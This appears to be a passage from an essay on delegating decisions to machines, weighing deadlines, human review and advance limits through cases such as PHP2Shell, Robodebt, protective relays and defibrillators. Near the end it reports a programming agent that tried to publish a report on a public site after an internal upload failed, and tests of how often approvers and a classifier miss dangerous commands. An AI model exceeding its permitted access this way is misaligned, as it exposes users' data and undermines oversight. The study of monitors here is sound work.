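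Attacks increased very quickly after the release. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, recorded thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. The count was in the tens of thousands forty-five minutes after the announcement, in the hundreds of thousands after two hours, and in the millions by early the next day. A security start-up said it had built a working attack in less than a day.

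An administrator who went to bed just as the fix came out could therefore have woken up to a wave of attacks. Installing the update is quick, but not everyone is awake and ready to do it. Automatic updates solve that problem, and they are a sensible form of delegation in this case.

Automatic updates can also spread mistakes faster than people can stop them. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It distributed such updates quickly to protect customers from new attacks. Staff withdrew this one after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, or roughly 1,800 a second. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those computers first and waited two hours, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

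But waiting two hours in the PHP emergency would have left the other 99% exposed to hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks. How long to wait therefore depends on whether a faulty fix or a fast attacker is more dangerous.

### Going offline to gain time

Some organisations avoided that choice by disconnecting. *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the PHP team knew of no complete protection apart from the update. Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains why websites were going offline while administrators installed the update. Constantin reports that Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and European governments disconnected servers. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

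An attacker cannot reach a server that is disconnected from the internet, so its administrators can take as long as they need to install and check the update. They only have to be quick in disconnecting it, and the day's notice gave them time to prepare for that.

Suppose a company loses £10,000 for each hour its website is offline, and needs six hours to update the site safely. Taking it offline for the update costs £60,000. If a break-in would cost £5 million, this is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during those hours is above 1.2%. A hospital whose doctors need patient records during operations would also have to count the harm to patients, and might be right to stay online.

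Attackers were slower than many people had feared. The German cyber agency, the BSI, had expected them to move much faster, but on 22 October officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen an attack succeed. By the end of the month there had been no wave of mass break-ins, although many servers remained unpatched. Whittaker attributes this partly to the months of secrecy and partly to luck, because the flaws happened to be hard to exploit.

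Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. This is hard to judge from the outcome, because the operators of a site that closed cannot know whether anyone would otherwise have broken in. Closing may have been the right decision even for sites that nobody would have attacked, if the risk looked high enough at the time.

Secrecy may gain less time in future. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, notes that Amazon traced an attempted attack to 17 October, four days before the public release. Whittaker suggests the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. As AI gets better at finding flaws, attackers will more often discover them before the fix is ready.

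### When a deadline can be lengthened

Who can lengthen a deadline, and how, depends on where it comes from.

| Source of the deadline | Who can lengthen it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Physical danger | Designers and operators, beforehand | Lower speeds or earlier warning |
| Competitors under a common authority | That authority | Rules that slow everyone down, such as batch auctions |
| A rival state | Both states by agreement, or one alone | Forces that can survive a delay |
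| Attackers exploiting a flaw | Defenders | Secrecy before the fix, or disconnecting |

Lengthening a deadline works best when there is a safe way to wait. Disconnecting a website is safe and loses only business, but a warship cannot get out of the path of a missile ten seconds away. If waiting is safe but expensive, people have to weigh the expense against the harm a fast machine might do before anyone could stop it.

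Gaining time is hardest when a rival benefits from the hurry. An exchange can slow down all its traders at once, but a state that slows down alone may lose a war. Scharre finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but does not know how it would work in practice. Limiting automation to narrow uses such as defending ships and bases, where a mistake is less likely to start a war, might be more realistic.

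People must also be able to learn something useful in the extra time. During the false alarm of September 1983, the Soviet Union could have used its hotline to ask Washington whether the United States had launched missiles. But as Scharre points out, the Americans would have denied it whether they had or not. A few more minutes would have been more useful for checking ground radar, which did not depend on the satellites that had raised the alarm.

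## Whether slower decisions should stay with people

An organisation that takes its website offline to install a security fix gains hours to decide what to do next. Most decisions allow at least that much time. A bank can spend days on a loan application, and a court can spend months deciding a sentence. Under the restrictive claim, people should make all of these decisions, however good AI becomes at them.

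### Being slower and being too late

A person is too slow to decide when to inflate an airbag, because an airbag that inflates late is useless. A lawyer who needs a day to check a contract is slower than an AI system that can check it in an hour, but still has plenty of time if the client doesn't need the contract until Friday.

AI is now faster than people at a great deal of work like this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the work that AI can do as a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same ones, and fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,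 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November, more than three working days. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and the figure now doubles about every 3.6 months.

A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that the agent works for 27 hours, because according to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The tasks are also mostly in software and have clear instructions, so horizons for other kinds of work may be quite different.

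Even 12 hours is more than a day of skilled work. If AI were allowed to make any decision it can make faster than a person, it could take over nearly everything it is able to do, and the restrictive claim would reserve for people only the decisions that AI couldn't make anyway. The boundary would also move every few months as models improved, even though the decisions hadn't changed. The speed criterion therefore makes sense only if it applies to decisions with a real deadline, one that passes before a person can respond.

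Real deadlines are not always sharp. An insurer serves its customer better by settling a claim in a day than in a week, but the money still helps after a week. If every small loss from waiting counted as a deadline, nearly every decision would be urgent. It seems fairer to call people too slow only when their answer would come too late to do most of the good it could have done. Some cases will be borderline under this test, but people clearly have time to decide on a contract due on Friday.

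It is also unclear what counts as a decision. An agent that spends an hour writing a program chooses which files to read, how to arrange the code and which errors to fix first. None of these choices has a deadline, so read strictly, the restrictive claim would require a person to make them all, and the agent would be little use. Anyone defending the claim will want to exempt trivial choices, but then which decisions stay with people depends on how much they matter and not just on how much time there is.

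### Formulas and experts

The oldest objection to keeping slow decisions with people is that machines may make them better. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting such things as how well students would do at college and whether prisoners would break parole. Either an expert weighed the information about each person or a clerk entered a few facts into a formula. In about 20 studies, the formula nearly always did at least as well as the expert.

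In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. Most of these experts were under no time pressure. More information did not always help them, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview notes.

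Meehl also described the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. People can notice rare but decisive facts that nobody thought to put in the formula. But experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to make too many exceptions and end up less accurate than the formula alone. AI systems that can read a whole case file may also detect such facts, so this objection is weaker than it was in Meehl's day.

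### People and AI together

If a machine is better at ordinary cases and a person is better at exceptions, the two together should do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) checked this by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how many defenders of the restrictive claim would like AI to be used.

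They measured the differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 (possibly chance) |
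| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but whichever of the two was better at the task would usually have done better alone. The last two rows matter most for the restrictive claim. AI advice improved the decisions of people who were better than the AI, but people made the results worse when the AI was better.

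Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this happens. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so giving a person the final say added about 40 mistakes per 1,000 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

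These results may be too pessimistic about people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same studies and points out that most of them never told participants whether their decisions had been right, so participants could not learn when to rely on the AI. Tentative evidence suggests that people and AI together did better in the studies that gave this feedback. A doctor who learns months later how a patient fared gets feedback that most participants did not. But the experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. As AI gets better than people at more tasks, more decisions will fall into the last row of the table.

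Medicine offers some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits when clinicians worked with AI, but that they usually measured performance on a short task rather than patient outcomes.

A large Swedish trial called MASAI did follow the patients. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each breast scan. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans that scored 10 still went to two radiologists, but the rest went to only one, who could see the AI's assessment. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group. False alarms were about equally common (1.5% and 1.4% of women). Cancers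 that develop between screenings can mean that a scan missed something. In early 2026 the researchers reported 1.55 such cases per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other.

Nobody had to decide within seconds which scans needed a second reader, so under the restrictive claim a person should have decided. Letting the AI decide saved nearly half the work and apparently did the patients no harm. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that AI could screen women by itself. It supports a narrower idea from Vaccaro and colleagues, who suggest giving the AI only the parts of a decision it clearly does better. Only three of their 106 experiments had tried this.

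People are still better at some slow work, especially where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

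For now, there are good reasons to leave such work to people, but those reasons may not last. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### Decisions in bulk

Throughput is a separate problem for the restrictive claim. If a person spends 30 seconds on each of a million items, the work takes about 8,300 hours. Finishing it in a day would take more than 1,000 people working eight hours each.

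Spam filtering is far beyond this. Google says that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Even at two seconds a message, checking them would take about a million people. They would also have to read other people's mail, which most users would find worse than spam. A strict rule that people must make every decision they have time for would therefore end the service without giving anyone useful control.

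But the number of decisions is often a weak excuse for handing them to AI. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a week and a careful review of each takes half an hour. That is 500 hours of work a week, enough for about 14 full-time staff. At £30 an hour, each review costs £15, which is small compared with a loan of several thousand pounds. The bank may well have other reasons to use AI, including accuracy, but it can't claim that human review is impossible.

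Comparing the cost of a review with the stakes separates these cases better than counting them does. At £15 an hour, 30 seconds of someone's time costs 12.5 pence, which is too much to spend checking an unwanted advertisement but very little to spend checking a decision about somebody's home. Where review is expensive, people can check a sample, or only the decisions that someone disputes. Both methods leave most decisions with the machine, so neither satisfies the restrictive claim.

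### Decisions that people make badly

Studies of experts can make human decisions look better than they usually are, because people make most decisions without an expert. Someone choosing a pension may put it off for weeks, spend one tired evening on it and then pick the provider whose name they recognise. Software doesn't have to be very accurate to improve on this, and it can be much cheaper and quicker.

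There is evidence that such choices can be very poor. A 2017 study by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor looked at employees of a large US company who could choose from many health insurance plans. Most chose a plan that would cost them more than another available plan no matter how much medical care they needed. Their mistakes cost them the equivalent of about 24% of their premiums, and older and low-paid employees were more likely to lose out. A simple program could have found the better plan.

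This is a good argument for giving people advice, but the restrictive claim already allows that. A program could recommend the better plan and leave the choice to the employee. The argument supports delegation only if people ignore the advice, or if making the choice is itself a burden, as choosing insurance is for many people.

If people want software to make decisions about their own lives, it is hard to see why a rule should stop them. They bear the consequences and can usually take the decision back. But when an employer or a government hands over decisions about other people, those people have not agreed to it and may have no way out. The claim that slower decisions should stay with people treats both cases alike, but it is much more plausible for the second.

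### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can go wrong when a government automates decisions about people despite having plenty of time to make them. The scheme looked for past benefit overpayments, some of them several years old, so no deadline required automation. The government automated the work to save money.

People on benefits had to report what they had earned each fortnight, while the tax office held figures that usually covered a whole year. Before Robodebt, staff at the Department of Human Services picked out cases where the two did not match and looked into them, often by asking employers for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. In 2016 the department introduced an automated process:

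1. The system compared the income that a person had reported with the tax office's record.
2. If the figures differed, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct their income online.
3. If the person did not reply, or could not find old payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year.
4. It recalculated the person's benefits from these averages and demanded the difference, often with a 10% recovery fee.

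The department was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week, as many as it had previously handled in a year.

Averaging works only for people whose income is steady, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights. It bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

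The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In November 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was not valid, and the next year it announced it would repay the money. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action, and a further A$475 million in September 2025.

In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet left out the need to change the law. Two mothers told the inquiry that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The government had expected to save about A$4.7 billion, but the commission calculated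 that Robodebt had cost about A$565 million more than it saved. The commission's 57 recommendations included creating a clear way to challenge automated decisions and letting independent experts examine the rules behind them.

In Robodebt, people chose the unlawful method and the system did simple arithmetic, so it is not quite a case of a machine judging worse than a person. A clerk told to average incomes would have sent the same bills, and a program that used fortnightly payslips could have got them right. Human review also failed to stop the scheme. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed its system.

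Still, keeping the decisions with staff would probably have prevented most of the harm. Staff used to look for the missing payslips, but the automated process left that work to the people who received the letters. At the old pace, a bad method would also have reached about one-fiftieth as many people each year. The department could have afforded more staff. The average debt was about A$4,000, and if each case had taken an hour, about 530 full-time staff could have handled 20,000 cases a week.

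### How speed changes a judgement

Robodebt would have been wrong at any speed, but making a decision faster can change what kind of decision it is. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) distinguishes four aspects of speed.

*Duration* is how long it takes to reach a judgement. A message that reads like a death threat may turn out, a few posts later, to be a joke between friends about a surprise party. Even a very intelligent moderator can't know this if they decide at once, because the later posts haven't been written yet.

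*Timing* is whether the judgement comes before or after the act. A website that checks videos as users upload them can block a copyright violation before anyone sees it. But it also blocks videos that the copyright owner would have left up as free publicity.

*Frequency* is how often someone is judged. Susser distinguishes checking whether someone broke a rule from assessing what they are like. More frequent checks make a speed camera or an ankle monitor more precise. An assessment, such as whether someone is good at repaying loans, is supposed to draw on a long record. If software updates it after every event, each lapse counts against the person at once, and they have less chance to put it right.

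*Lived time* is how the person being judged experiences the process. They need time to understand a decision before they can learn from it or challenge it.

If a borrower misses a payment on Monday and pays on Thursday, a lender who reviews the account at the end of the month finds it paid, while a system that checks every hour records three days of default. Some US lenders fit cars with a device that can disable them as soon as a payment is late. According to Susser, they mainly do this to borrowers with poor credit scores, while other borrowers get time to pay. Poorer borrowers therefore face what Susser calls a tripwire instead of the assessment that better-off borrowers get.

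Fast decisions may not save time overall. Social media companies that automated moderation later had to build slow appeals processes to deal with the mistakes. When the US state of Indiana automated welfare applications, the contract rewarded call centres for answering quickly but not for getting decisions right, which encouraged staff to close cases early. In both examples, the organisation saved time partly by leaving other people to deal with its mistakes.

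The argument supports slower judgements more than it supports human ones. A computer can analyse a message in a millisecond and still wait a day for the rest of the conversation, and it can review a loan once a month as easily as once an hour. An overworked human moderator, meanwhile, may give each post only a few seconds. Susser does not claim that speed is always bad, and points out that the US Constitution guarantees a speedy trial. The argument does count against automation indirectly, because a company that can judge its customers every hour at almost no cost will be tempted to do so.

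### Decisions about people

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, give a more direct reason for keeping some slow decisions with people. They think people and machines do different jobs when making decisions about people, and that two common arguments for automation wrongly assume the job is the same. The "Awful Human Argument" is that people decide so badly that machines are bound to be better, and the "Better Together Argument" is that machines at least improve human decisions.

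They argue in part that machines give more weight to what is easy to count. A university that admits students by test scores alone is consistent, but it will miss an applicant with an unusual talent, and it can't balance the class. This objection applies more strongly to the scoring systems they mostly had in mind than to the AI of 2026, which can also read an applicant's essay and references.

Their point about goals has held up better. A court can be right or wrong about whether someone committed a crime, but a prison sentence has no correct length in the same sense, because the length depends on what punishment is for. A program may predict better than a judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, but that doesn't determine how much the risk should add to the sentence. The sentence may also change the risk, for example by giving the prisoner an education or cutting them off from work. This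 limits how far the research on formulas applies, because it showed that formulas beat experts at predicting outcomes that someone could later check, and many decisions about people are only partly predictions.

Solove and Matsumi also argue that consistency can make bias worse. Suppose ten employers each have a different prejudice. An applicant whom one of them rejects may still get a job with another. If all ten use the same biased software, all ten will reject the same applicants. It's a fair point, but inconsistency is unfair too, because two people who commit the same crime may get very different sentences from different judges. One bias in a program is also easier to find and correct than the separate prejudices of ten employers, provided that someone outside can inspect the program.

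The last part of their argument is a problem for the restrictive claim itself. They cite further evidence that people rely too heavily on algorithms. In one experiment, participants received the warnings that a Wisconsin court requires about COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The warnings had no significant effect on participants' decisions. If judges can't disregard a risk score once they have seen it, leaving the decision to them may require keeping the score out of court.

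Even if they are entirely right, their argument covers far fewer decisions than the restrictive claim. They limit it to decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people, and mostly leave aside uses such as self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and farming. Filtering spam and planning a driving route are no more urgent than a judge's decisions, but nothing in the argument suggests that people should take over these tasks.

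### A default that evidence can overturn

The restrictive claim does not work as a general rule, because having time to make a decision is not a reason for people to make it. The rule would forbid spam filters, which nobody wants to replace with people, and it would have required a person to sort the Swedish breast scans even though the AI did it well. It would also keep people driving where driverless cars crash less often, since people have time for most driving decisions.

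Keeping slower decisions with people is more convincing as a default for decisions that seriously affect particular people who have not agreed to let a machine make them. An organisation that wants to delegate such decisions should have to produce evidence first. This would be needless work for trivial or easily reversed decisions, such as sorting mail or choosing a route. Whether a decision is serious enough for the default to apply depends on the harm it could do, not on how quickly it must be made.

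The evidence should come from the decisions in question. An organisation can have people alone, the AI alone and both together decide the same sample of cases, and check which was right most often. Because there is no deadline, the AI can run for months without any of its decisions taking effect. If the Australian government had compared a few hundred automated debts with people's payslips, it would have discovered the problem with averaging before sending any letters.

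Such a test may also show that giving a person the final say makes the results worse, as it did with the fake hotel reviews. Leaving the final say with a person then means accepting more mistakes. That may be justified in cases like sentencing, where no test can show which answer is correct and where it may matter to the defendant that a person made the decision.

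## Setting limits before the machine acts

A power grid has to disconnect a short-circuited line within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve. Engineers can instead decide months beforehand how much current is too much. A machine then applies their rule, and they check afterwards whether it acted correctly. Stock exchanges likewise decide in advance how far prices can fall before circuit breakers halt trading.

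When people are too slow to act, a machine has to act for them, but people can still set the rule beforehand. The permissive claim leaves out this possibility. Protective relays and implanted defibrillators have worked this way for decades, and few people object to either.

### Protective relays

When a tree touches a power line, the current can rise to many times its normal level and destroy equipment. A protective relay measures the current and tells a switch to cut off the line if the current is dangerous. Engineers at the company that owns the line choose the settings. One common type of relay uses a formula from an international standard:

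t = k × 0.14 / ((I / Iₛ)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the delay in seconds before the relay acts, I is the measured current, Iₛ is the threshold the engineers chose, and k is a number they set to make the relay slower or faster. With k = 0.1, a current of twice the threshold trips the relay after 1 second, and a current of ten times the threshold trips it after 0.3 seconds. Mild overloads often pass by themselves, so the engineers allow them more time. They also give neighbouring relays different delays, so the one nearest the fault acts first and fewer customers lose power.

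A relay on a high-voltage line and its switch together usually act in less than a tenth of a second, while a simple human reaction takes about a quarter of a second.

A relay can fail to trip, which lets the fault do more damage, or it can trip needlessly and cut off a healthy line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, generally gives owners 120 days to determine whether their equipment acted wrongly. In most recent years, between 5 and 10% of operations were mistakes, and most of those were needless trips. Wrong settings are among the most common causes, so many errors come from decisions engineers had plenty of time to make.

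The worst such error in North America happened on 14 August 2003. Several lines in Ohio had sagged into trees and shut down, so other lines carried more current. Just before 4:06 p.m., a relay on one of them measured high current and low voltage, which together resemble a distant short circuit. The line was only overloaded, but the relay disconnected it. Within about seven minutes the failure had spread to other lines and power stations, and some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

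A joint US–Canadian investigation concluded that operators might have prevented the blackout from spreading by first cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron. But their alarm software had failed nearly two hours earlier, and they had not noticed. NERC later required engineers to set relays to tolerate much heavier loads, in most cases at least 150% of the line's rated capacity. People used a slow review to correct the rule that relays apply at high speed, but only after the blackout.

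### Implanted defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation, the lower chambers of the heart quiver instead of pumping. The patient faints within about ten seconds and dies within minutes unless a shock restores the rhythm. An implanted defibrillator counts heartbeats through a wire in the heart. If the rate stays above a threshold for long enough, the device charges, usually checks the rhythm again and delivers a shock. The shock typically comes 10 to 20 seconds after the fibrillation began.

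A cardiologist chooses the threshold and the delay, starting from the manufacturer's recommendations. In the MADIT-RIT trial (2012), the cardiologist Arthur Moss and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the device and showed that these choices matter a great deal.

| Programme | When the device treats a fast heartbeat | Patients it treated wrongly |
|---|---|---|
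| Conventional | From 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds, and from 200 after 1 second | 20% |
| High threshold | Only from 200 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds | 4% |
| Long delay | From 170 after 60 seconds, from 200 after 12 seconds, and from 250 after 2.5 seconds | 5% |

Treatment here includes bursts of rapid pacing as well as shocks. The risk of death was about 55% lower with the high threshold than with conventional programming. It was also lower with the long delay, but that difference may have been chance. Many fast rhythms stop by themselves within seconds, so a device that acts at once treats patients who would have recovered anyway, and needless treatment may itself harm the heart. Conventional programming, which responded fastest, therefore had the worst results of the three settings, though all three responded faster than a doctor could.

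Some errors have nothing to do with the threshold. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling a defibrillator wire because it sometimes broke. The company had supplied it for about 268,000 patients. A broken wire can produce electrical noise that the device counts as a very fast heartbeat, and some patients received repeated shocks while fully conscious. Defibrillators record the heart's signal around each treatment, so cardiologists can see whether a shock was necessary and change the settings. Medtronic later used the typical pattern of the noise to write software that warns of a failing wire.

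### Where advance limits work and where they fail

Both machines deal with a danger that a sensor can measure, and engineers or doctors know in advance what to do about it. The possible situations are also few. Three yes-or-no measurements give eight combinations, and a team can agree on the right action for each in an afternoon. With 30 measurements there are more than a billion combinations, too many for anyone to go through.

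Rules also fail in situations that nobody considered. The wire's noise looked like a heartbeat and the overloaded line looked like a short circuit, so both machines followed their settings and did the wrong thing. A person might have seen the difference, but not in time. The practical remedy is to find such cases through tests and reviews. This works best when the cases are rare and each one does limited harm.

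Separate machines can each follow sensible rules and still cause a disaster together. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high. Power plants disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher for the remaining plants, and the system collapsed in under half a minute. The Spanish government found that some plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the permitted limit. Even if every plant's setting suited its own equipment, someone responsible for the whole grid would have to check how the settings worked together.

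AI systems that learn from data are harder to limit in advance, because their behaviour doesn't come from a threshold that an engineer chose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company's programming agent, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Someone who had allowed the agent to share files might never have thought to forbid that.

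Users of such agents can avoid interruptions by writing rules in advance about which commands may run without approval, but they tend to write very broad ones. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active users of the command-line version allowed any command. Another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which barely limits the agent either, since a short program can do almost anything.

Limiting what an agent can reach is often easier than listing everything it may do. A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can't touch the rest of the computer or the internet. If the sandbox has no holes, people can know that the agent won't delete files outside it without having to predict the agent's behaviour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approach as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. The agent also becomes less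 useful as its access shrinks, so these limits suit some tasks much better than others.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for meaningful human control over a machine. Under the tracking condition, the machine must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

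An implanted defibrillator only partly meets the tracking condition. Doctors implant it to prevent sudden death without needless suffering, but it responds mainly to heart rate. If a patient runs for a bus and their heart rate reaches 180 beats a minute, a device with a low threshold may treat a healthy heart. A higher threshold, or a check on the shape of the heart's electrical signal, makes the device's responses fit its purpose better.

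An implanted defibrillator cannot detect that a patient's wishes have changed. Someone dying of cancer may no longer want shocks, but the device will keep giving them until a doctor switches that function off. In 2004 Nathan Goldstein and colleagues interviewed relatives of 100 patients who had died with one of these devices. The relatives recalled a discussion about switching it off in only 27 cases. Eight patients had received a shock in the minutes before death, though their devices may have been working exactly as set.

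The tracing condition is easiest to meet when a cardiologist has chosen the settings for a particular patient, understands them and reviews the recorded shocks. It is harder to meet if the clinic left the factory settings in place, because the patient's doctor may not understand them and the manufacturer's engineers, who understand the device, know nothing about the patient.

Neither condition requires a person to act within the time window, so a defibrillator can be under meaningful human control while no doctor knows that the patient has collapsed. By the same reasoning, someone who approves every action of a machine they do not understand has little control over it. The conditions do not settle whose reasons should count when a patient, a doctor and a hospital disagree, or how closely a machine must follow those reasons, so they are more useful for finding weaknesses in control than for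 certifying it.

### Approving each action

Where there is time, organisations often also have a person approve what the machine proposes. This safeguard depends on the person noticing when the machine is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it.

Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both kinds of error in 1999 with a simulated flying task. All participants had instruments that were always right, and some also had an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, participants followed it about 65% of the time.

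Most of these participants were students, but experts make similar mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

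Repeated requests for approval make the problem worse. According to Anthropic, users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or change a file. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and people should approve them. To find out whether users notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

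Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, a separate AI classifier, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

People had stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might pay more attention if the checker had already handled most requests, but the test did not measure that.

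The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Anthropic also sells the product and wants customers to let it work for longer without interruption. Its data from real use show a similar pattern but are less conclusive. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. Users often chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

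In August 2026 Anthropic began making the checker the default for most individual users and small teams. Decisions still go to a person when the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. In adversarial tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the checker missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

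People seem to supervise agents better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people are reading the plans. Anthropic data from late 2025 and early 2026 suggest that users make a similar shift as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, but experienced users also interrupted it more often.

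Approving a plan is much like setting a relay, because a person decides at the start, with time to think. A person who must approve something every few seconds slows the system down but has little time to use their judgement, as may have been the case for the officers who reportedly approved military targets in 20 seconds. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the company executive Tony Bader adds that even a careful approver may see only the options the AI has ranked and filtered. He recommends recording what the system left out and giving staff a practical way to disagree.

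### Giving the person a defined role

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that accuracy is only one reason to involve a person in a decision, so a person may still be worth including even if people often miss mistakes. The three US law professors disagree with one another about how far to trust algorithms, so they take no side on whether people or machines should decide. They criticize lawmakers for adding a person without deciding what that person is for.

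"Humans in the Loop" calls one version of this mistake the MABA-MABA trap, after the old engineering shorthand for what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that an algorithm is bad at something people are good at, and adds a person to the process. But the person and the machine affect each other, as studies of automation bias show, so the combination may lack the strengths of either.

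Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles. The last column below, added here to their scheme, covers whether a person has to be fast to fill each role.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Does the person have to be fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and unusual cases | Yes, unless someone can undo the action |
| Resilience | Take over or shut down when the system fails | Depends on how fast the failure spreads |
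| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | No |
| Dignitary | Treat those affected as people rather than data | Rarely |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | No |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone is doing something | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No, slowness is the purpose |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a person | No |
| Interface | Help others to use the system | Rarely |

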